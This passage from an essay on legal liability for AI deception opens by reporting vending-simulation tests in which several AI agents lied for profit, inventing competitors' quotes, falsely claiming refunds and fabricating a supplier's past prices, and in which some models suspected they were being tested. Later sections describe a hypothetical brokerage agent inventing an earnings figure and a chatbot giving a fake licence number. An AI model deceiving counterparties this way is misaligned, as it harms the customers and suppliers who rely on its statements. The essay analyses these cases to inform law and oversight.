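Larger and newer models have also lied in pursuit of profit, without special training by the researchers. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year, then scores it on its final bank balance. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its instructions tell it to do whatever it takes to maximize the balance, so the test invites underhanded dealing in a way that El and Zou's prompt did not.

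Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of about $8,018 on this test early in 2026, partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund and by deceiving suppliers about its purchase history, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no such deception by the newer Opus 4.8, which also earned less. But in June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 lying to a supplier about a cheaper rival.

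Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of a vending test version in which several models compete, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

The most detailed account is Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026. While negotiating with a new supplier, Claude Opus 5.5 wanted to claim that its previous one had been cheaper, so it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as the old supplier's prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the fake price.

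| Model | Average final balance | False statements reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Invented a quote from its current supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competitors' quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Misstated one wholesaler's price to another |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented a supplier's past prices |

The most successful model, Astra, never lied, so deception was not necessary for a high score. But a company choosing a model by its financial results might still prefer GPT-6 Sol, which earned 93% of Astra's balance at about an eighth of the running cost.

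Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. A lawyer would try to prove that a human trader lied in much the same way, but US law doesn't yet treat a model's reasoning as anybody's state of mind.

### What simulated buyers leave out

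A simulated customer can't return a faulty watch case, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou acknowledge that real buyers might know enough to spot a fabrication and punish the seller, which would weaken the pressure toward false claims. They did test part of their result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result.

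That test is better evidence for the sales gain than for the rise in deception. Only 38 people made the 925 choices, so the choices were not independent, and nobody spent any money. The researchers also did not train a model on human choices, which they would need to do to learn whether real customers also reward false claims.

The vending tests have a different weakness, because some models realize that the customers aren't real. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In November, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the research paper behind the test and suspected that customers' complaints were part of a test, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. A model may lie more than it would to a real person if it believes nobody will be hurt, or less if it suspects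 it is being tested.

Evidence from real businesses is still limited. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and run them with real customers. Ten of the 15 shops it displayed had sold nothing, and all 15 were losing money. The simulations show that a sales goal can lead AI agents to make false claims that nobody asked for, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in real shops.

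### An invented earnings claim

Suppose a US brokerage firm lets an AI agent email its clients about shares and rewards the agent for the trades that follow. The agent writes to a retired client that profits at Calder Pumps, an invented company, rose 40% last quarter. Calder's published figure was 4%. The client buys 400 shares at $50 and later sells them at $38, losing $4,800. Nobody at the firm read the email or wanted the agent to lie.

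The main federal rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942 under the Securities Exchange Act. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling a security. Parts (a) and (c) forbid fraudulent schemes and practices. Both the SEC and investors can sue under the rule.

The claim about Calder is clearly untrue and almost certainly material. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) explains that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. The firm could reply that Calder's real results were public and already part of that mix, but this is a weak reply to a client who relied on a broker to know them.

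### Who made the statement: *Janus*

Rule 10b-5(b) applies only to whoever "makes" a false statement. The Supreme Court defined the word in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). Investors accused a fund management company of helping to write misleading prospectuses for the Janus funds, which were legally separate from it. By five votes to four, the Court held that the maker of a statement is the person or entity with "ultimate authority" over it, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. The funds had that authority, so the management company had not made the statements, even if it drafted them. The majority compared the company to a speechwriter, who drafts a speech but does not control what the speaker says.

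A court would probably find that the firm made the statement in the Calder email, even though the agent chose the words and when to send them. The firm's lawyers could argue that the statement had no maker because no person exercised authority over it. But authority is a power to control, and the firm had that power even if it never used it. Similarly, a chief executive who signs a report without reading it is still responsible for making the statements in it. The email also carried the firm's name, and the Court treated attribution of this kind as strong evidence of who made a statement. The agent can't be the maker because it is not a legal person.

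*Janus* is more useful to the developer, which resembles the speechwriter. It supplied the system that produced the words, but the firm decided to use it on its clients. The same reasoning probably protects a software company that sells a ready-made sales agent, unless the company keeps control over what the agent sends. The SEC can pursue those who knowingly or recklessly help someone else commit fraud, but a 1994 Supreme Court decision bars investors from suing for such help under Rule 10b-5.

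### Passing on a falsehood: *Lorenzo*

*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) closed part of the gap that *Janus* had left. Francis Lorenzo, who worked at a small brokerage firm, emailed potential investors that a waste-to-energy company had $10 million in confirmed assets, although he knew that its recently reported assets were worth less than $400,000. Lorenzo's boss had supplied the content, so under *Janus* the boss was the maker of the statement. The Court held by six votes to two that someone who spreads a false statement with intent to defraud can still violate parts (a) and (c) of the rule.

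This would cover a broker at the firm who noticed that the 40% figure was wrong and forwarded the email to other clients anyway, but not one who forwarded it innocently. The majority also said that liability would typically be inappropriate for someone only tangentially involved in sending a message, such as a mailroom clerk. A company that hosts the agent's email account is arguably the modern equivalent of that clerk.

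*Lorenzo* therefore widens the group of people whom the rule can reach, but each of them still needs a guilty state of mind.

### Whose state of mind

In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove scienter, which it described as a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Negligence is not enough. The federal appeals courts also accept recklessness, which they commonly define as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading buyers. The speaker must have known of the danger, or it must have been so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it. Investors have to plead facts that support a strong inference of scienter before they can demand the firm's internal documents. Since *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), that inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent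 explanation.

A company has no mind, so courts look for an employee whose state of mind they can attribute to it. If a human broker had invented the 40% figure, courts would normally attribute the broker's intent to the firm, much as they hold employers liable for other wrongs that staff commit at work. But an AI agent invented the figure, so no employee had that intent.

Courts disagree about how closely the person with the guilty mind must be connected to the statement. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2004 that it would look at the state of mind of the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information or wording for it. Nobody at the brokerage firm both played one of those roles and knew the figure was false. The analyst who knew Calder's real results had nothing to do with the email, and courts are generally unwilling to combine one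 employee's knowledge with another's words.

The Seventh Circuit has been more generous to investors. In a 2008 opinion in the *Tellabs* case, Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Investors could establish the company's scienter without naming the guilty official, because someone who knew the truth must have approved so dramatic an announcement. That inference depends on people approving what the company says, so if an AI agent can send announcements on its own, even a dramatic falsehood no longer suggests that anyone knew about it.

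A court could instead look at the state of mind of the system's builder. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over cryptocurrency trades that two parties' software had made at about 250 times the market price. The court examined what the programmer knew, because the software did only what it was programmed to do. That approach works much less well for a language model, whose builders could not have predicted the sentence about Calder.

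A court would probably treat the agent's logs as a record of how a tool had malfunctioned, even if they contained a calculation like the one Opus 5.5 made when it invented its supplier's prices. The same calculation in a human broker's notebook would be valuable evidence for a prosecutor. The logs would matter much more if a manager had read them and left the agent running, because the manager's knowledge could then count as the firm's.

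This gives firms a reason not to check what their agents say, as the knowledge test in the Rytr decision did for companies that build agents. Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as recklessness or even knowledge, which limits the benefit of not checking. But a manager who never thought to read the logs is harder to hold liable than one who refused to.

### Reliance and loss

Even if the client could prove scienter, a private claim under Rule 10b-5 would be difficult. The client must show that the agent's false statement caused both the purchase and the loss. The market price already reflected Calder's real results, so the client paid a fair price for the shares. If the price later fell because a Calder customer went bankrupt, the false statement didn't cause the fall.

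Personalization makes it harder for clients to sue together. When a company lies to the whole market, investors can often rely on a presumption that the lie affected the share price, and can bring one case for everybody. They can't presume that a private email moved the price. If the agent told each of 2,000 clients something slightly different, each client would have to prove what they read and that it persuaded them. Few would find that worth the cost for a loss of $4,800.

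The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, but under Rule 10b-5 it must still prove scienter.

### Claims that need only negligence: *Aaron*

The SEC can also use Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities. The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that the section's three parts don't all require the same state of mind. Salesmen at a brokerage firm had been falsely telling investors that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, was about to make a small car. Lawn-A-Mat's lawyer telephoned Peter Aaron, a manager at the firm, to complain, but Aaron did not stop the salesmen. The Court had to decide whether the SEC needed to prove that Aaron had acted with scienter.

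The Court held that the SEC must prove intent under Rule 10b-5 and under Section 17(a)(1), which forbids schemes to defraud. But Section 17(a)(2) forbids obtaining money or property by means of an untrue statement, and its wording does not suggest that intent is required. Section 17(a)(3) forbids any practice that "operates or would operate" as a fraud on the buyer, which the Court read as focused on "the effect of particular conduct on members of the investing public". This makes Section 17(a)(3) very like an effect-based code, even though it is part of fraud law.

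Both provisions fit the Calder email. The firm earned money from a purchase that followed an untrue statement, and using an agent that repeatedly invents earnings figures is a practice that deceives buyers. The SEC would have to show that the firm was careless. That would not be hard if the firm had skipped an obvious precaution, such as running a simple program to compare every earnings figure in an email with the company's published results. A firm that ran such a check, tested the agent and still missed one strange error would have a reasonable defence.

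Investors generally can't sue under Section 17(a), but they may be able to sue under state law. Many states have statutes based on the Uniform Securities Act, whose 1956 version lets a buyer recover from a seller who used an untrue statement, unless the seller proves that it did not know the statement was false and could not have found out with reasonable care. The buyer can return the shares and get the price back with interest, without showing that the false statement caused the shares to lose value. A buyer suing a broker who solicited the purchase would still have to persuade the court that the broker counts as a seller, and states differ on that.

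| Claim over the Calder email | Who can bring it | State of mind | If nobody at the firm knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5(b): making a false statement | SEC, investors | Intent or recklessness | Fails, unless using the agent was itself reckless |
| Rule 10b-5(a) and (c): scheme or spreading a falsehood | SEC, investors | Intent or recklessness | Fails on the same condition |
| Section 17(a)(1): scheme to defraud | SEC | Intent or recklessness | Fails on the same condition |
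| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | SEC | Negligence | Survives if the firm was careless |
| State laws based on the Uniform Securities Act | Investors | Seller must prove reasonable care | Survives unless the firm proves it |
| FINRA Rule 2210 content standards | FINRA | None | Survives |

Supervisors may also escape some of the usual consequences. The Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC punish a broker for failing to supervise "another person" who breaks securities law, and an AI agent is not a person. A court might not read the Act so literally, but Congress plainly wrote those words with human salespeople in mind. FINRA's separate supervision rules don't have this gap.

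The position is different when people at the firm make claims about the agent. According to Velikodny, the SEC found that Delphia, an investment adviser, had falsely claimed to use clients' data in its AI, and that Global Predictions had made performance claims it could not support. People wrote the marketing at both companies. If the brokerage firm tells clients that its agent quotes only verified figures, someone chose those words and either knew or could have found out whether they were true. Velikodny wants the SEC to always treat unsupported claims about AI as material and to require audit trails, which would also help investigators reconstruct what the agent had told clients.

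### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that if liability depends on intention and AI has none, companies could gain immunity simply by using AI. They propose judging an AI system's behaviour by objective standards and holding the people and companies who design, deploy and use it responsible for meeting them.

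They describe two ways to do this. A court could presume that an agent intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, as courts sometimes do with people. Or it could ignore intent and ask whether the company took reasonable care, or in some fields hold the company liable regardless of care. Either way, a company could not lower its legal duties by replacing a human salesperson with software.

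Ayres and Balkin's argument also depends on why the law protects people who make honest mistakes. In US defamation law, public figures must prove that a speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The rule exists partly so that people won't be afraid to discuss public affairs. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program can't be afraid, so they compare a defamatory chatbot to a defective product rather than a careless journalist.

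The comparison applies only partly to securities law. Fear of liability can't silence a brokerage agent, but it might lead the firm to switch off an agent that mostly gives clients accurate information. The scienter requirement also protects companies from expensive lawsuits over every statement that turns out to be wrong. Congress had this aim in 1995 when it made such suits harder to bring.

In *Hochfelder*, the Supreme Court based the scienter requirement on the wording of the Securities Exchange Act, so neither a lower court nor the SEC can replace it with negligence under Rule 10b-5. A presumption that the firm intended foreseeable consequences might be easier to reconcile with *Hochfelder*, since it is a way of proving intent. But a presumption that could never be rebutted would in effect abolish the requirement.

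### Is using the agent reckless?

One reply to Ayres and Balkin is that existing law may be enough, because a firm can be reckless in deciding to use an agent. Gary Gensler took a similar approach as SEC chair in a February 2024 speech at Yale Law School. He distinguished between harm that someone programs an AI system to cause, predictable harm, and truly unpredictable harm. For predictable harm, he asked whether the person who deployed the system had knowingly or recklessly disregarded its foreseeable risks.

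Evidence from sales simulations supports this argument. After the 2025 and 2026 reports, a firm that rewards an agent for trades and doesn't check its emails can hardly say that nobody could have expected false claims. The argument is stronger if the firm's own tests have found such claims, or if clients have complained and managers, like Aaron, have done nothing.

Scienter usually concerns the particular statement. A firm can know that language models make mistakes without knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that Calder's profits had not risen by 40%. Suppose a firm's tests show that one email in 1,000 contains an invented figure, and it sends 100,000 emails anyway. It expects to mislead about 100 clients, though it doesn't know which ones. A court could fairly call that reckless, since the firm went ahead expecting some clients to be deceived. It could also conclude that 99.9% accuracy is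 better than most human sales teams achieve and that the firm acted sensibly. The answer would probably depend on how cheaply the firm could have caught the errors.

A recklessness standard would reach the worst cases but leave out firms that were only careless. Investors would also struggle to plead recklessness, because the test results and complaints are in the firm's files.

### Does strict liability deter useful systems?

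The other reply concerns the stricter version of the proposal, under which the firm would pay whenever its agent deceived a client. A firm might then give up a useful system, even one more accurate than its staff.

The effect of holding a firm strictly liable for its AI agent depends on how the law treats its human brokers. Suppose brokers make a false claim in two of every 1,000 emails and the agent in one, and each false claim costs a client $2,000. The average harm is then $4 per email from the brokers and $2 per email from the agent. Under strict liability, the firm pays the full $2 for each agent email. If clients must prove fault to recover for a broker's false claim, and succeed for a quarter of those claims, the firm pays $1 per broker email. The firm would therefore pay less in liability by using the brokers, even though they do twice as much harm.

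The objection is therefore strong against strict liability that applies only to AI. It is much weaker if the firm is equally liable for its human brokers, because the agent would then be the cheaper choice. It is also weaker against a negligence standard, under which a firm that tested and checked its agent properly would pay nothing for the remaining errors. Ayres and Balkin propose something like this for copyright, where a company that takes sufficient steps to reduce the risk of infringement would be protected even if some still occurred. For brokers, those steps might be checking figures against published accounts, screening emails before they go out and stopping the agent when errors appear.

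Under a negligence standard, the client bears the loss if the firm was careful. Strict liability would shift that loss to the firm, which can spread it across all its clients. The choice hardly matters when the false claim is an earnings figure that a simple program could have verified, because the firm would be liable under either standard.

### Rules that don't ask about intent

None of this changes the effect-based codes. FINRA's content standards cover the Calder email even if the firm did not know the agent had sent it, and the FTC and the CMA could act against the invented silicone watch case on the same basis.

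A firm's state of mind still affects the sanction after the violation is proved. FINRA's guidelines recommend heavier sanctions for intentional or reckless misrepresentation than for negligence, so a firm whose AI agent made false claims may face a smaller penalty than one whose broker lied, even if the agent misled far more people. FINRA can offset this by considering how many clients were affected.

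UK law gives the client a more direct remedy. A private client who loses money because a broker broke the "fair, clear and not misleading" standard can sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive. The broker has a defence if it took reasonable steps to comply, so the case would depend on how it tested and checked the AI agent.

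## When the speaker needs a licence: AI in legal services

A broker whose AI agent misleads a client may have to pay compensation or a fine. A lawyer in the same position can also lose the right to practise, because only people and firms with a licence may provide certain legal services. In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, licensed Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its whole service through software.

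### How Garfield collects a debt

Garfield chases unpaid invoices for businesses and can take a debt of £10,000 or less through the small claims court. *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, an article on the legal news site Legal Futures, describes the steps. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded Garfield with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist.

1. The client uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the claim is too old to bring, looks at company records to see whether the debtor is solvent, and advises whether the client has a claim.
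2. The client chooses a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter threatening court action for £7.50, and reviews the facts before the letter goes out. The letter makes clear to the debtor that Garfield is an AI system.
3. If the debtor replies, Garfield asks the client for any information it needs to assess the debtor's reasons, then drafts a response.
4. If the debtor still does not pay, Garfield can issue a claim, apply for judgment if the debtor ignores it, or respond to a defence. It can also prepare the documents and written argument for a trial.

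A language model does some of the drafting, but a rule-based program that follows the court's procedures has overall control. Young told Thomas (2026), for the International Bar Association article *Future of law*, that this design greatly reduces invented content.

### The SRA's conditions

Young spent eight months satisfying the SRA. Under the conditions the SRA described, named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. Garfield takes each step only with the client's approval. It cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases. The firm also had to show how it would check quality, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest, and it must carry insurance like any other law firm.

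The main difference from the Air Canada case is that Garfield has named solicitors, whom the SRA can question and who could lose their careers. Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot, but no particular employee had to answer for what it wrote.

The client's approval is a weaker safeguard. Clients know whether they finished the job and what they charged, so they can catch a wrong date or amount. But they want their money, and few will object to a letter that overstates their legal position. The risk falls on the debtor, who did not choose Garfield and may not have a lawyer. Solicitors must not mislead clients or opponents, so the debtor's protection depends largely on the solicitor who reads the letter.

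Garfield's results cannot show whether its letters are fair. Young estimates that 70% to 80% of letters before action, both at Garfield and at many other firms, lead to payment or another settlement. That figure would count a debtor who pays a bill they never owed as a success.

### Who reads the letters

At launch, Young was reading every document Garfield generated. He planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results.

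That plan became riskier in September 2025, when the High Court ruled in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* that staff without a practising licence could support a solicitor in litigation but could not conduct it. The ruling left it unclear whether software could. According to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, Young replied that Garfield "is not a person" under the Legal Services Act 2007 and so cannot conduct litigation. He added that a solicitor checked each document before it went out, and that he would hire more solicitors if there were too many for him to read.

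His first argument is clever but has an implausible consequence. If only a person can conduct litigation, software could make every decision in a case without breaking the Act, while a paralegal with twenty years' experience could not. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, said in its guidance that nobody could be certain how a court would treat an AI system that made key decisions in a case, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur*.

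In March 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's approach and held that unlicensed staff may carry out litigation tasks if a licensed lawyer keeps responsibility for them and exercises proper direction and control. Legally, the lawyer is then the one conducting the litigation. The case was about human staff, but the reasoning suits software better than Young's argument did, because it depends on the lawyer's control and not on whether the assistant is a person.

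The SRA rewrote its guidance in response. *Effective supervision* allows a lawyer to direct work by setting up a clear process that sends unusual cases to a supervisor. For standardized, low-risk work, the supervisor may need to see only a small sample, as long as it includes work that nobody asked them to look at. AI output still needs "appropriate human review". Sampling would seem to be enough for a £2 reminder but not for a reply to a disputed claim. Young has said that defended claims take the most time to check but are only about 2% to 5% of cases.

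Garfield still handles few enough claims that solicitors can check every document instead of a sample. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that by mid-2026 its clients had started more than 600 claims in just over a year, and it had recovered or resolved more than £500,000. That is about 11 claims a week. If each claim produces five documents that take ten minutes each to read, one solicitor can read them all in about ten hours a week. A hundred times as many claims would need about 30 full-time solicitors.

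The price of the letters limits a solicitor's review more tightly. If a solicitor's time costs the firm £60 an hour, ten minutes of reading costs £10, more than the £7.50 Garfield charges for a letter. A two-minute check would use up the price of a £2 reminder. Garfield can recover more once a case reaches court, but a firm that sold only letters could not afford to have a solicitor read each one properly.

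### What Garfield has won

In 2026 a freelance consultant, Tamires Camal Taquidir, used Garfield to sue a client who owed her £7,000. She could not have afforded lawyers to prepare the case. Garfield wrote the claim, the reply to the client's counterclaim and four witness statements. She chose to have a human barrister argue the case at the hearing, and the judge awarded her the full sum.

The quality of Garfield's work is harder to judge from one victory. A television documentary in autumn 2025 compared it with a trainee solicitor by having each prepare court papers for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours, at a price of £1,080, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know who had written which papers, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information, but the builder said he would choose Garfield.

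In February 2026 the SRA licensed a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, which advises on immigration and does not use generative AI. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* explains that the firm's system turns the law into fixed decision paths, so the same facts always produce the same answer. A lawyer can check the paths once instead of reading every answer, although the system may miss an exception that nobody wrote into it. Rose (2026) reports in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that LawFairy completed its first consumer case in November, for a Swiss national seeking a UK visa.

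### American rules for lawyers and their software

According to Thomas, no other country had followed the SRA in licensing firms like these as of April 2026. American lawyers may use AI under their own licences. Most states base their conduct rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's (ABA's) Model Rules.

Rule 7.1 forbids a lawyer to "make" a false or misleading communication about the lawyer's services. If a law firm has lost several cases and its chatbot tells a visitor that it has never lost one, the statement is plainly misleading. It is less clear that any lawyer made it. The Supreme Court's *Janus* test creates the same difficulty in securities law.

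Rule 5.3, on help from people who are not lawyers, fills part of the gap. Managers and direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that such help meets professional standards. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", which makes it easier to apply to software. But a lawyer is responsible for specific misconduct only if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or, as a manager or supervisor, learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A lawyer who never reads the chat logs can avoid learning of misconduct, but is hardly making the reasonable efforts the rule requires.

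In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the ABA advised that how much a lawyer must check AI's work depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large number of contracts need not read every one if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. But the ABA advised that lawyers may not leave AI alone to do work that requires their own judgment, such as giving legal advice or negotiating a client's claim. An American version of Garfield would probably need a lawyer to read its replies to debtors.

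The Florida Bar (2024) addressed chatbots that talk to prospective clients in a nonbinding advisory opinion on lawyers' use of generative AI. According to LawNext's *Florida Bar Ethics Opinion OKs Lawyers Use of Generative AI* (2024), lawyers are responsible if a chatbot misleads prospective clients or communicates in an inappropriately intrusive or coercive way. Lawyers must also tell people that they are dealing with an AI program, not a lawyer or an employee. Under the opinion, the chatbot's conduct is judged by its effect on the visitor, and the lawyer is responsible regardless of what the lawyer knew.

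### A voice agent phones accident victims

Suppose an injury law firm buys a voice agent and gives it each day's road accident reports. The agent phones the people named in them, 2,000 a month, often while they are still in hospital. It asks kindly about their injuries, explains truthfully that the firm charges nothing unless it wins, and offers to text an agreement that they can sign during the call.

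American lawyers have long faced limits on approaching accident victims. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the punishment of a lawyer who had visited an 18-year-old driver in hospital, while she was in traction, to sign her up as a client. He later visited her passenger with a hidden tape recorder. The state did not have to prove that he had harmed either of them. The Court reasoned that such conversations usually have no witnesses, so a rule requiring proof of harm would be very hard to enforce.

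Model Rule 7.3 now bans soliciting clients for profit by "live person-to-person contact", with exceptions for people such as other lawyers, relatives and former clients. The Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* use the same words and define them in an official comment. The definition covers live telephone calls and other real-time spoken or visual communication between people, in which someone faces a direct personal encounter without time for reflection. It excludes text messages and other writing that recipients "may easily disregard".

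The firm would argue that the rule does not cover its agent, because there is only one person on the call. The comment gives a live telephone call as an example of person-to-person contact, which suggests that its drafters assumed a person at each end. A prosecutor for the state bar could reply that the agent is the firm's instrument, as agency law treats software, so the contact is between the firm and the victim. A letter is also contact between a firm and a person, but unlike the call, it isn't live.

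The prosecutor's reading fits the reasons for the ban much better. The comment describes a person who may already feel overwhelmed facing a trained advocate who presses for an immediate answer. The victim gets the same questions and the same offer whether the caller is a paralegal or a program. Another reason for the ban, that nobody can check what the caller said, is somewhat weaker here because software can record every call, although the firm would hold the recordings. A disciplinary panel would probably side with the prosecutor, but a lawyer facing suspension could fairly ask it to read an unclear rule in the lawyer's favour.

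The Kansas Courts' *Rule 7.3 Solicitation of Clients* avoids this problem by banning solicitation by "in-person, live telephone, or real-time electronic contact". The ABA used similar wording until 2018, when it introduced "person-to-person", partly to let lawyers use texts and online chat. The change made sense for messages that a busy lawyer typed, but it left less protection against a machine that can answer at once, at any hour, for as long as the victim keeps replying.

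| Rule | Human caller | AI voice agent | AI agent that texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota: "live person-to-person contact" | Banned | Disputed | Allowed |
| Kansas: live telephone or real-time electronic contact | Banned | Very probably banned | Probably banned if the exchange is live |
| Both states: coercion, duress or harassment | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| England: unsolicited approaches to the public to advertise legal services | Banned | Banned | Banned |

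The texting agent shows even more clearly why a rule about form is weak. The ABA's drafters assumed that people find writing easy to ignore, but the AI shopping assistants in the bookshop experiment persuaded people entirely in writing. An agent that texts an injured person at 3 a.m., answers every worry within seconds and keeps returning to the agreement could be harder to put off than a phone call.

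An agent can gently press someone into a decision without coercion, duress or harassment, so the separate ban on those does not cover it. Rule 7.1 doesn't help either if everything the agent writes is true. An effect-based test would prohibit any approach, whatever its form, that would leave an ordinary injured person without a fair chance to think before signing. It would rule out the voice agent and the 3 a.m. texts but allow a single polite message that the person could answer next week.

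An effect-based test is harder to enforce. A state bar can use telephone records to prove that a call took place, but it needs a recording to show that the call was too insistent. *Ohralik* is still good authority for avoiding that burden. States could keep a ban on form but define it from the recipient's side, as a ban on any live conversation that the firm starts, whether a person or an AI does the talking. They could use the effect-based test for written messages, where a transcript exists.

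Other law would already stop many of these calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 statute, which generally requires marketers to get a person's consent before calling them with such a voice. People can sue for at least $500 per call, so 2,000 calls without consent could cost the firm $1 million a month. But marketers often collect consent in the small print of online forms, so a victim who had asked a website for a repair estimate might have agreed to the call without noticing.

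### Chatbots that claim a licence

The injury firm's lawyers are licensed, but some chatbots have claimed professional qualifications that nobody behind them holds. The best-known disputes in 2025 and 2026 involved health, and especially Character.AI, where users create characters for others to talk to.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its Character.AI app heavily. She alleged, among other things, that a character had claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its characters' output, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss most of the case on that ground. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was responsible for the character's claim to be licensed.

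Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 under the state's medical licensing law. According to the state, an investigator told a character presented as a psychiatrist about feeling sad and empty, and the character claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. The company replied that its characters are fictional and for entertainment, and that every chat carries a notice saying so.

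That reply is persuasive for most role-play, where users know that a character's claims about itself are fictional. But someone who describes symptoms and asks whether the doctor is licensed is trying to check a fact. Under an effect-based test, a general notice that the characters are fictional would do little to correct the false impression given by a specific licence number.

Attribution is also more complicated than it was for Air Canada. A user wrote the psychiatrist's description, the model generated the false licence number, and the company runs the service. The user may have intended a harmless game, and no person chose the number.

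California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars developers and deployers from using terms that imply that an AI system holds a health care licence or that a licensed person is giving its advice. The ban covers the system's behaviour as well as its advertising, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The rule is effect-based, so it still allows health chatbots that do not mislead users about licensing.

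Illinois went further in August 2025 by allowing only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Penalties reach $10,000 per violation. Nevada similarly forbids companies from representing that their AI systems can provide professional mental health care.

The Illinois approach is simpler to enforce against a product sold as a therapist, since the state does not have to examine what the product told anyone. But it also bans such a product when it is truthful and useful. In a Dartmouth trial published in 2025, people with depression who used a purpose-built therapy chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the chatbot's messages during the trial, so the result is better evidence for supervised chatbots than for unsupervised ones. The result still suggests that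 a state could license such a system under a named clinician, as the SRA did with Garfield.

### What the named human adds

The licence gives one person a strong reason to be careful, because the SRA can act against a solicitor who lets false statements through. This already happens with legal research. In *Ayinde* (2025), the court referred a solicitor and a barrister to their regulators after false citations appeared in court papers. Law Gazette reported that the SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. In August 2026 the SRA issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, which reminds solicitors that they remain accountable for their work however they prepare it.

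In the citation cases, a lawyer could have found the problem by looking up the cited cases. Checking is duller at a firm like Garfield. In April 2026 a lawyer there still checked the language model's documents but seldom changed them, and Young told Thomas that the human in the loop may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

He may be right, but rare corrections don't prove it, because a reader who changes nothing may be looking at excellent letters or may have stopped paying attention. Airports test for this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage and counting how many the screeners spot. Garfield could plant 40 faulty letters among those its solicitor reads. If the solicitor caught 38, the rare corrections elsewhere would be good evidence that the software works, but if the solicitor caught only ten, the signature would be close to a formality.

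One of the SRA's fictional case studies describes how that can happen without AI. Six paralegals at a conveyancing firm use a template to advise clients about leases from one property developer. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template. The supervising partner makes no meaningful checks and does not investigate the first complaints, so the firm gives wrong advice for more than five years. It is fined £15,000. An AI system that relied on the old terms could make the same mistake for far more clients in a week.

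Eleonora Dimitrova, a law graduate writing in Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), argues that checking output should not be a firm's main control. She expects the SRA to ask why the firm chose the system and what risks it identified before using it, though the SRA's own guidance still calls for human review. A named solicitor can choose a system and assess its risks even when there are too many letters to read, as the review arithmetic for brokers showed. Garfield, for example, is designed so that it cannot propose case law, which prevents a whole class of errors without anyone reading a letter.

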